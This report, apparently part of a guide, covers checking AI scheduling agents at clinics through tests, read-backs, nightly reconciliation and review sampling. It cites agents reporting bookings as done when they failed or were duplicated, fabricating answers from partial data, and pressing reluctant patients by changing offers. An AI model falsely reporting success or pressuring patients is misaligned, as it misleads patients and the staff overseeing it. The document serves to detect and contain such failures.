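| Eligible | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Reached | 400 | 700 | 75% more |
| Booked | 150 | 300 | 100% more |
| Still booked a day later | 144 | 240 | 67% more |
| Screened | 120 | 150 | 25% more |

In this example, the vendor could truthfully say that its agent doubled bookings, but screenings rose by only a quarter. Half of the agent's bookings led to a screening, compared with 80% of the staff's. The lower rate may not reflect poor work, because the agent reached 300 more people, and people who are hard to reach may also be less likely to attend. The 30 extra screenings are a real benefit if the two groups were alike at the start, which the clinic can arrange by assigning patients at random.

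At $20 per result, the clinic would owe $6,000 for bookings, $4,800 for bookings still in place after a day, or $3,000 for screenings. A vendor would presumably charge more for results that are harder to achieve. Suppose it sets its prices so that the bill is $6,000 under each measure, then makes the agent more insistent. This adds 100 bookings, of which 10 are still in place after a day and 5 lead to a screening.

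| What the clinic pays for | Price | Original bill | Added by the 100 extra bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A booking | $20 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| A booking that lasts a day | $25 | $6,000 | $250 |
| A completed screening | $40 | $6,000 | $200 |

Under the first contract, the vendor earns $2,000 for five more screenings and 95 appointments that mostly waste the clinic's time.

### Paying by result

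The case for paying by result is still good. The clinic owes nothing for unanswered calls or conversations that don't lead to a booking, and a vendor that earns nothing from a failed booking has a reason to fix the cause. PHTI (2026), a guide from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, draws on interviews with more than 50 employers, health plans, vendors and other specialists. It reports that many digital health companies now offer contracts that tie more of their fees to validated measures.

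A vendor can raise the number of results without helping patients. Its agent might press someone who is hesitating, or offer a slot that her insurance doesn't cover. It might keep a difficult call that staff should handle, because a transfer earns the vendor nothing. This can happen without anyone at the vendor intending it, since engineers who compare versions of the agent by billed bookings will tend to keep the pushier one. In χ-Bench, some agents kept changing an offer until a reluctant patient agreed.

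If the vendor bills from the agent's own reports, the clinic also pays for false successes. The clinic should calculate the bill from its schedule instead and set rules for the obvious disputes. Moved visits, visits canceled and rebooked in the same week, and duplicates shouldn't count as new bookings.

If the clinic pays only for completed screenings, the vendor waits weeks for its money and loses the fee when the clinic's machine breaks down. The vendor also has a reason to neglect patients who seem unlikely to attend, such as those without transport, who may need the outreach most. A sensible compromise is to pay part of the fee for bookings that last a day and the rest for screenings. In the example, paying $12.50 for each such booking and $20 for each screening would again total $6,000, and the 100 extra bookings would add only $225. The clinic should still judge the campaign by screenings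 per 1,000 patients on the original list, because that figure falls if the agent skips people.

### Consent, notice and reply

A contract that pays for "confirmed appointments" leaves open who has confirmed what. The word can refer to three different events:

| Event | When it happens | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient consents | Before the write | She agreed to a particular date, time and place | Whether anything changed in the schedule |
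| Software sends a notice built from the system of record | After the write and the read-back | The schedule contains the appointment in the notice | Whether she received it, and whether it is what she wanted |
| The patient replies | After the notice | Somebody with access to that phone or email accepted the details | Whether that person was the patient |

For a mammogram, the agent might ask, "Shall I book Tuesday, December 15, at 9:40 a.m. at the Main Street clinic?" If the patient says "yes," she consents to the booking. After the read-back, the software texts her the saved details and asks her to reply 1 if they are right or 2 if they aren't. She can then compare the saved entry with what she wanted, much as the telecom customers in Advani's tests could see whether their phones worked.

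The notice is useful only if it comes from the schedule. If the agent writes it, as CareConnect's agent wrote its emails, the notice repeats what the agent already believes. The odds that an appointment exists, after a notice arrives, are:

odds after = odds before × P(notice | appointment exists) / P(notice | no appointment)

Here P means probability, and the vertical line means "given that." Suppose one reported success in nine is false, roughly as in the airline tests, so the odds that a reported success is real start at 8 to 1. An agent that sends a text after every "you're all set" sends it whether or not the appointment exists, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay at 8 to 1.

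Now suppose the scheduling software sends the notice, for 98% of real appointments and 0.1% of appointments that don't exist. When a notice arrives, the odds that the appointment exists rise to 7,840 to 1. When none arrives, they fall to about 1 to 6, so the appointment probably doesn't exist. Google's *Learn about Healthcare appointment availability* similarly advises patients to call the office if they receive no confirmation from the provider. Google doesn't send its own confirmation email for health-care bookings because the appointment is in the provider's system.

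### When the patient doesn't reply

A patient who doesn't reply to a text may have read it and agreed with it, or may never have seen it. Suppose a clinic texts 1,000 patients about their appointments, 50 of which are wrong. If 60% of patients with a correct appointment reply to accept it, and 40% of those with a wrong one reply to report the error, 410 patients stay silent. Thirty of them, or 7.3%, have a wrong appointment, compared with 5% of all patients. A clinic that counted silence as a "yes" would therefore accept 30 of its 50 errors.

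Calling all 410 patients would take a lot of staff time. The read-back has already shown that each entry matches the stored request. Staff can therefore start with the patients for whom a mistake would be most serious or most likely, such as those with urgent visits, a number that changed during the call, or a notice that bounced.

A wrong phone number can defeat the check. In the canceled December visit, the phone company reported that it couldn't deliver the text, which gave the clinic a warning. If the wrong number belongs to somebody else, the phone company reports a successful delivery. The stranger probably ignores the text, and the clinic can't distinguish that from a busy patient not replying. The stranger might also reply 1. If the text mentions a mammogram, the stranger learns something about the patient's health, so the notice should just say "appointment."

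The risk is greatest when the contact details come from the same conversation as the booking. In the sample request from Zocdoc's developer booking guide, the software that books a visit also supplies the patient's phone number and email address. If the agent mishears both the day and the phone number, the notice that should reveal the mistake goes to someone else's phone.

The software should therefore send the notice to the number that was in the patient's record before the call. If the caller gives a new number, it should send the notice to both. This also alerts the real patient if an impostor cancels her visit. If a patient has no earlier record, the agent can ask her to reply to the text before she hangs up. Her reply shows that the number reaches the person on the phone. It goes to the text-message service, so the clinic doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of it.

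### Reminders and attendance

A reminder is a poor test of whether a booking worked, because it is meant to get the patient to an appointment that already exists. If the appointment is missing, the system sends no reminder. If it is on the wrong day, the reminder repeats the wrong date, and the patient may not notice the mistake.

Companies that sell scheduling software generally say that contacting patients before a visit improves attendance. Zocdoc's *Review bookings quickly and reach out so patients know what to expect* tells practices that this contact reduces no-shows and cancellations, but gives no figures. The effect surely depends on the clinic, the length of the wait and the wording of the message, so an operator that pays for an agent's reminders should measure the effect on its own patients.

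The simplest way to test the new reminders is to assign patients at random to the current reminders or the new ones, then compare attendance among everyone in each group. Comparing patients who replied with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who answer texts are probably more likely to attend anyway. If attendance is now 80%, the clinic would need about 900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85%. The clinic would also learn how many patients reply, which it needs to know before deciding how much staff time to set aside for those who don't.

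### When the patient sends her own agent

So far the agent has worked for the clinic, but patients are now starting to use their own. Zocdoc, an American company that lets patients find doctors and book visits online, opened its booking platform to patients' agents on October 28, 2026. Hughes (2026) reports in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* that agents must register with Zocdoc and get the patient's consent before booking or canceling. Health systems may be less welcoming. According to Bruce (2026) in *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer, Nabile Safdar, thinks health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own.

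*Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse could book through Zocdoc by December 3 and that, according to Zocdoc, bookings by AI agents had doubled about every 12 days since early September. That would be roughly a 180-fold increase in three months, but without a starting number, we can't rule out that these bookings are still a small share of Zocdoc's business.

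Zocdoc is also paid by result. Its chief executive, Kharraz (2026), writes in *Will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?* that doctors pay Zocdoc a fee when it helps them book new patients, and that eligible agent partners can earn revenue as well. A patient's own agent may therefore belong to a company that profits when she books. Practices can at least check the charges in a Zocdoc report that lists each appointment's status, who canceled it and whether there was a booking fee.

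Kharraz also argues that an agent can generate an answer but not a real reservation. Even the booking system's first reply may not show whether a reservation exists. In *Appointments*, part of Zocdoc's developer documentation, the sample reply to a successful booking request has the status "pending_booking." The *Glossary* defines this as a request that Zocdoc has received but not yet confirmed, and says to expect confirmation within 24 hours. Another possible status is "booking_failed." Agents such as Muse connect through a different interface and may receive different fields.

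The wait matters because Zocdoc appointments typically take place 24 to 72 hours after booking. The practice might confirm a visit only shortly before the patient leaves for it, or reject it after the patient has left. Even a booking already on the practice's calendar can fall through, since Zocdoc asks practices to check within 24 hours that they accept the patient's insurance and can treat the problem.

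A person can phone the clinic about a vague confirmation, but software needs the details as separate fields with fixed meanings. The table compares Zocdoc's sample first reply with the later status query in Zocdoc's *Get appointment by id* (version 1.22). It also includes the appointment record that Amazon's *Local Booking SPI* requires from salons and similar businesses that take bookings through Amazon's Alexa+ assistant.

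| What the confirmation should contain | Why | Zocdoc, first reply | Zocdoc, status query | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment identifier | To look up, move or cancel the right visit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Status from a fixed list | To tell a request from a booking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start time with its time zone | To compare with what the patient wanted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who and where | To catch the wrong doctor or clinic | Only the office's phone number | As a code | Business name; staff member optional |
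| Patient | To catch a booking for the wrong person | Only the developer's own identifier | Only the developer's own identifier | No |
| Time of the last change | To tell a new answer from an old one | No | Yes | No |

None of the three returns the patient's name or date of birth. If an agent books a daughter's visit under her mother's details, its software can't detect the mistake from these replies. The software would have to compare the developer's identifier with its own records, and that identifier could be wrong for the same reason.

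A pending booking should also include a deadline field, so that the software can check again on time and the patient knows when to call. The response to a rescheduling request should include a field for the status of the original appointment. Zocdoc has a status called "reschedule_failed," but its definition doesn't specify whether the patient still has her original time. The agent shouldn't tell her that she does until the software has queried the appointment again.

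The confirmation can also become outdated. Zocdoc's *Webhooks* describes automatic notices that Zocdoc sends to other companies' software when a practice changes an appointment. Each has a signature, which is a code computed from the message, its time stamp and a secret key:

signature = HMAC(key, time stamp and message)

HMAC is a standard method for computing such codes. The receiving software repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If its result matches the code and the time stamp is recent, the notice came from someone with the key and nobody altered it on the way. A language model without the key can't invent a valid notice, so the developer should keep the key where the model can't read it. A valid code doesn't show whether the appointment is the one the patient wanted.

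These notices list what changed, such as the start time, but the sample doesn't include the new value, so the software has to query the appointment to get it. Delivery can also be slow. If the receiving server doesn't respond, Zocdoc tries up to 15 times over about four days, and many visits would be over by then. If the server responds with an error code, Zocdoc doesn't try again. The software should also query the appointment on its own schedule, for instance the evening before the visit and again a few hours ahead.

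The patient should get a notice that doesn't pass through her agent. Zocdoc's *Care Access Network Bookings* tells practices that patients who book through partner sites receive an email with the details. But if her agent also manages her inbox, it may file the email and give her its own summary, so she would still depend on the agent's account. A text to the phone number the clinic already has is more likely to reach her directly.

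## One clinic's week of appointment changes, checked step by step

Patients can check their own appointments by text message, but many never reply, so the clinic has to check every change itself. In an invented example, a clinic's AI agent reports 800 appointment changes in one week: 480 new bookings, 200 moves and 120 cancellations. Staff would need about six minutes to check each change, or 80 hours in all.

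### Forced errors before launch

Before the agent takes a real call, the clinic tests it on a copy of its EHR with invented patients. AWS's checklist for launching its own agent with Epic includes "Error handling validated" but doesn't list the errors to try. The clinic creates errors with a small program that runs between the integration software and the test EHR and can block a command, delay it or change the reply.

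| Forced error | What the program does | What the patient should hear |
|---|---|---|
| Refused write | Replies that the visit type needs a referral | The clinic can't book this yet, and why |
| Slot just taken | Gives the slot to another invented patient after the agent offers it | That time has gone, and here is another |
| Timeout, nothing saved | Discards the command | "Pending" |
| Timeout, change saved | Passes on the command but discards the reply | "Booked," once the read-back finds the visit |
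| Timeout, change saved late | Holds the command for five minutes | "Pending," and the schedule must end with one visit |
| Wrong details saved | Alters the command on its way to the EHR | "Pending" |
| Incomplete list | Returns only half of the patient's upcoming visits | Nothing that treats the list as complete |
| Failed read-back | Blocks the query that checks the schedule | "Pending" |

The three timeouts look identical to the agent. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated runs with writes such as charges, support tickets and emails. When a service had saved the change but lost the reply, the strongest models checked for the change before resending it and created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs. When the command was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and resent it, which created a duplicate in 56% of runs. In 90% of all the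 runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

Ordinary software that checks and then resends has the same weakness. Li proves that checking alone can't rule out a duplicate unless there is a known limit on the delay. Resending once and checking again a few minutes later would find most duplicates but wouldn't prevent them. The clinic therefore resends a booking only if its EHR can recognize a repeated command, and otherwise leaves the booking to staff.

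Wrong and incomplete data need separate tests because agents notice them less often than error messages. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so in some of the 58.8% they probably hadn't detected the wrong value. Telling the agents to check each result made no difference.

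*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 2,100 runs by four agents. Agents gave a false answer in 15.3% of runs when the system denied access and in 38.3% when it returned only part of the data. An instruction never to make up values helped with explicit errors but not with partial data, because the agents didn't detect that anything was missing. In a clinic, an agent that receives only half of a patient's visits might wrongly tell her she has nothing booked in January.

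Two of those four agents ran on Llama models from 2024, so newer models may do better. The agents gave false answers in 25.6% of runs, up from 17.3%, when Kaynar and colleagues removed their written reasoning. A phone agent may skip that reasoning to answer faster, so the clinic should test the agent with the settings it will use on real calls.

The clinic tests every error with bookings, moves and cancellations, except for a taken slot, which doesn't apply to cancellations. It simulates 20 calls for each of the 23 combinations, or 460 in total. It repeats each combination because an agent can handle the same task differently from one run to the next. In Kraishan's trials, two runs of the same task with no fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The clinic therefore also needs runs without a forced error, or it may blame the error for ordinary variation.

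For each try, the log has to show that the forced error happened. Some of Kraishan's faults never occurred, because the agent didn't call the affected tool. The log should also show what the agent had seen before it spoke. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though the agent had different information in each. An agent that says "booked" after seeing the visit on the schedule is safer than one that guesses correctly, but both would pass a test that checks only the outcome.

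Tests should also cover how the agent handles callers' speech. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation* describes tests at three levels of difficulty: single requests in synthetic speech, replayed recordings, and whole conversations with a simulated caller. *Agentic AI*, from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and AI developers, lists reliable identity checks and speech recognition that works across accents among the priorities for phone scheduling.

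If a test fails, the vendor fixes the problem and the clinic reruns the test with the same error. In *AgentCheck* (Mazumder, 2026), a retry rule raised the weakest agent's success rate on timeout errors from as low as 30% to 100%. With out-of-date data, the agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever the fix. A single false confirmation in the 460 calls delays the launch, because the software around the agent is supposed to make false confirmations impossible.

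### Who may say "booked"

On live calls, ordinary software gives the confirmation, and only after a successful read-back. If the read-back fails or takes longer than 20 seconds, the patient hears, "Your request is pending. We'll text or call you by noon tomorrow."

The software also has to stop the model from confirming changes in its own words. If the model writes text for a separate speech program, the software can search that text for "booked," "canceled" or "all set" before the patient hears it. The list needs equivalents in every language the agent speaks, and it will still miss some phrases. Some voice models produce speech directly, which may leave no text to search in time. With those, the clinic has to rely on instructions and tests of how well the agent follows them.

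This week, 766 patients hear a confirmation and 34 hear that their request is pending. Each pending request creates a staff task, and the software checks that the task is in the queue before it promises the patient a reply. If a patient has lost her old visit and has no new one, staff have 15 minutes to handle the task while the clinic is open. Other tasks have a two-hour deadline, or 10 a.m. on the next working day for calls after closing. A missed deadline alerts the manager.

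In 16 of the 34 cases, the change appears on the schedule a few minutes later. The software runs the read-back again, texts the patient and closes the task. Staff deal with the other 18.

### Matching reports and schedule every night

Each night, a program compares two lists. The first, from the agent's logs, contains every change the agent reported, with the details the patient confirmed before the agent submitted it. The second, from the EHR, contains every change made under the agent's service account, with the current state of each appointment. The program matches entries by appointment number where it can, and otherwise by patient, clinician and time.

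The table gives the week's totals. They describe the agent's own work, before staff repaired anything.

| Result | Count | What had happened | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 778 | The schedule agrees with the report | Nothing, unless the call is in the weekly sample |
| Claimed but absent | 9 | The EHR never saved 7; the other 2 disappeared when a clinician's leave blocked the date | Book the visit, at the original time if it is still free |
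| Wrong details | 7 | 5 had the wrong clinician or visit type; a receptionist later moved the other 2 | Correct the agent's errors, and make sure the patient knows about any later change |
| Duplicate | 6 | The EHR saved 4 twice; in 2 cases a delayed command arrived after staff had booked by hand | Ask the patient which visit to keep if the times differ, then cancel the other |
| Present but unclaimed | 5 | 3 calls dropped before the agent recorded a result; the agent left 1 cancellation out of its report; an administrator ran 1 test under the agent's login | Listen to the call the same morning, tell the patient, and restore any visit she didn't cancel |

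The first four rows add up to the 800 reports. The five unclaimed changes are not in that total, so a program that started only from the agent's reports would miss them.

A manager who compared only the totals would find no problems, because there were 800 reports and 800 changes in the schedule. The changes consisted of 778 matched changes, 7 with wrong details, 10 from the duplicates (staff made the other two entries) and 5 unclaimed.

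Problems affected 22 of the 800 reports, or 2.75%. In 18 of those cases, the patient had heard "pending." The other four patients heard a correct confirmation that a later change made wrong. To find such cases, the program has to recheck every future visit the agent has booked, as well as the day's changes. At 680 bookings and moves a week, with visits eight weeks away on average, that is about 5,400 entries, which software can check easily.

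The program can also fail. It should send staff a count every morning, even when it finds nothing, so that they don't mistake a missing message for a clean result. Once a week, the clinic adds a false report for an invented patient and checks that the program flags it.

### Listening to a sample

The 778 matched changes agree with the software's interpretation of each patient's request, which may differ from what the patient asked for. People have to listen to the calls to find misunderstood requests.

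Every week the clinic randomly picks 60 of the 680 bookings and moves, 30 of the 120 cancellations, and 10 calls in which the agent reported no change. Those 10 might include a call from a patient who asked to cancel and got an answer about parking instead. At four minutes a call, the review takes 6.7 hours.

A reviewer listens to the call and writes down what the patient wanted before opening the record, because seeing the record first would make the reviewer more likely to interpret the request as the agent did. The reviewer also notes anything false that the agent told the patient. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* warns that an agent can make up a policy detail and still reach the right end state.

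Finding no errors doesn't mean there are none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen changes contain no errors is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest rate still reasonably consistent with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, that gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% after 300 clean reviews, because an agent with that rate would produce a clean sample of 300 about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At this clinic, 1% would be eight patients a week. If the 300 reviews contain one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and if they contain two, it rises to about 2.1%.

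The rule holds only if reviewers notice every error and the agent stays the same. If reviewers notice only 80% of errors, 300 clean reviews are consistent with an error rate as high as 1.25%. At 60 reviews a week, the clinic needs five weeks to reach 300. If the vendor changes the model in the fourth week, the count starts again.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters. Getting the limit down to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean reviews, or 50 weeks.

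### Stricter rules for cancellations

This week, reviewers find no errors in the 60 bookings and moves but one in the 30 cancellations. A patient had said, "I can't make Thursday the 10th." The agent asked whether to take that visit off the schedule, and she said yes, assuming somebody would call with a new time. The stored request, the command and the schedule all matched.

One error in 30 is consistent with a true error rate as high as 15%, so staff listen to the calls for the other 90 cancellations. They spend six hours on this and find two more patients who wanted to reschedule. One of the three has already lost her slot to someone on the waiting list.

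Staff can later release a slot the agent booked by mistake, but if it cancels an appointment by mistake, another patient may get the slot within minutes. CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework* includes irreversible actions among its ten areas of risk. Yet many organizations start their agents on cancellations, reschedules and confirmations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Redefining patient access through agentic AI in healthcare call centers*, which quotes a vendor of such an agent. That makes some sense, because an agent doesn't have to choose a visit type or a slot to cancel an appointment, so it will probably make fewer mistakes, though each will do more harm.

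The clinic can limit the damage with four rules:

- The agent passes the call to staff if the visit is within 48 hours or is for surgery, cancer care or mental health.
- Before canceling anything, it asks whether the patient would like another time instead.
- It says the full date and the clinician's name, and waits for a clear yes.
- After the cancellation, the software texts the number already on file and keeps the slot free for 30 minutes, so that the patient can reply and get it back.

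Keeping a slot free for half an hour does almost no harm when the visit is weeks away. The clinic also reviews more cancellations than the 13 or 14 expected in a simple random sample of 90 changes.

### When to widen or suspend permissions

The clinic gives the agent permission separately for bookings, moves and cancellations, and decides in advance what will change each permission.

| Evidence | Action |
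|---|---|
| The agent passes the forced-error tests for one kind of change | The agent prepares those changes, and staff approve each one before the write |
| 300 reviewed changes of that kind contain no serious error, all on the same version | The agent makes them without approval |
| The nightly program finds more than 36 flawed reports in a week | Staff approve every change again until they find the cause |
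| One change to the wrong patient's visit, one unwanted cancellation, or one confirmation without a successful read-back | The clinic suspends that kind of change the same day |
| The nightly program doesn't run | The clinic suspends all of the agent's writes until it does |

A serious error is one that could make the patient miss the care she wanted, such as a visit on the wrong day.

The limit of 36 comes from the clinic's own record. In its first month, the nightly program found an average of 22 flawed reports a week. Even if the agent doesn't change, the weekly count will vary by about √22, or 4.7. A limit of 25 would cause a false alarm more than one week in five. A limit three standard deviations above the average, 22 + 3 × 4.7 ≈ 36, would cause one about every nine years and would still catch a doubling of the error rate within a week about 87% of the time. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation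 (T&E) Framework* advises organizations to set thresholds from a local baseline and revisit them as the mix of cases changes.

Under these rules, the clinic suspends the agent's permission to cancel because of the unwanted cancellations. It should enforce this in the EHR rather than in the agent's instructions. In Epic, an administrator should be able to remove the service account's access to the cancel command.

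If the software moves a visit by booking the new time and then canceling the old one, withdrawing the cancel command would leave every patient who moves a visit with two appointments. The clinic therefore has to suspend moves as well, which sends 320 changes a week back to staff and takes them 32 hours. The suspension lasts until the agent offers a new time before canceling and has passed its tests again.

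### What to require of the vendor

Some of these checks are possible only if the vendor agrees to them, so they belong in the contract:

- The software doesn't resend a booking automatically unless the EHR can recognize a repeat. In Li's tests, automatic resending cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. When every write accepted an identifier that marks repeats, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The EHR has to support such identifiers, so the clinic should ask its EHR company too.
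- The clinic can switch off bookings, moves and cancellations separately, within minutes and without calling the vendor.
- The clinic's software controls the confirming sentence.
- The vendor lets the clinic force errors in a test system.
- The vendor gives two weeks' notice before it changes the model, its instructions or the speech recognition, and keeps the old version running until the new one passes.
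- The agent's logs go to storage that the clinic controls.
- If another customer finds a fault that could affect the clinic, the vendor reports it within a day.

A small clinic may not get all of this. CHCANYS, an association of community health centers in New York State, says such centers face limited negotiating power with vendors, limited IT and stretched compliance teams. A clinic that can win only three points should probably choose the off switch, the logs and the ban on automatic resending, because staff can't easily make up for the lack of any of them.

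### Human schedulers also make mistakes

An obvious objection is that people book the wrong visits too, and that all this checking uses up the time the agent saves.

At this clinic, checking the agent's work takes up only a small part of the time the agent saves. Staff spend about eight minutes on each of the week's 27 problems (22 flawed reports and 5 unclaimed changes), or 3.6 hours in total. Adding the 6.7 hours of listening brings the total to 10.3 hours, or 13% of the 80 hours that staff would have spent making the changes themselves. The six extra hours on cancellations raise that to 20% in this unusually bad week. If staff listened to all 800 calls, at four minutes each, the listening would take 53 hours and use up most of the time saved.

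At a small clinic, checking takes up a larger share of the time the agent saves. A clinic with 80 changes a week saves only eight hours, but it needs the same 300 reviews to reach the same 1% limit. It could spread the reviews over several months, or pool results with other clinics that use the same version of the agent.

Published error rates for people who book ordinary clinic visits are hard to find, though there is plenty of evidence that people make scheduling mistakes. Surgical schedulers, for example, sometimes book an operation for the wrong side of the body. VA OIG (2005) found that VA schedulers had used incorrect procedures, so the reported average wait was 20.9 days when the actual average was 30.1. Directors of medical facilities didn't know that 2,009 veterans with service-connected disabilities had waited more than 30 days. These were errors in measuring waits, so they don't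 show how often a scheduler books the wrong visit.

The clinic can measure its staff's error rate by reviewing 300 of their pre-launch calls in the same way. This would reveal a large difference between staff and the agent but not a small one. Reliably distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 1% rate would take about 2,300 calls from each.

Even if the two rates were equal, the agent would still need the nightly check, because a faulty update can cause the same mistake in every call until somebody finds it. A tired receptionist may get a few bookings wrong, and a colleague may notice.

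### How this compares with published guidance

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and CHAI published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, general guidance that covers scheduling tools. It advises organizations to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample that resembles local use. It also recommends stating in the contract who will monitor the tool, and arranging for vendors to report updates that might require an extra check.

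The illustrative clinic checks its agent much more often than Joint Commission and CHAI recommend. They call for frequent checks of tools that inform or drive clinical decisions, while tools that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks can be checked periodically." They don't say how often that is, but they also tell organizations to consider what could go wrong if a tool performs poorly. An agent that cancels visits makes no clinical decisions, but it can cause a patient to miss her cancer follow-up, and a nightly comparison by software takes little effort.

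In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems. It covers their AI governance and safeguards but doesn't validate individual AI products, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains. A hospital's certificate is therefore no evidence that its scheduling agent books the right visits.

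CHAI's newer material on agents is closer to the clinic's procedure. Its measure of goal completion counts a task as successful only if the final state matches the goal and the agent took no unsafe or unauthorized action. But the material has few numbers on phone scheduling. It gives no threshold for how accurately a scheduling agent should capture names, dates and other details, and CHAI acknowledges that the study it cites for abandoned calls didn't measure them.

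CHAI (2026), in announcing its guide to AI agents, lists a requirement that an authenticated person approve an agent's output before it enters the EHR, which is stricter than the clinic's process. If this applies to appointments as well as clinical notes, staff would have to approve all 800 changes. That would take about 13 hours a week at one minute each, and every patient would have to wait for a confirmation. A read-back and a nightly check seem enough for a routine booking that staff can easily undo, but prior approval is worth the delay for a new kind of change or a visit that would be hard to replace.

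CHAI also cautions that many tasks are better left to fixed, validated software than given to an agent. Those tasks probably include some of the clinic's 120 weekly cancellations. If a reminder reads "Reply C to cancel your visit with Dr. Lee on Thursday, December 10, or M to move it," software can process the reply without a language model having to interpret it.
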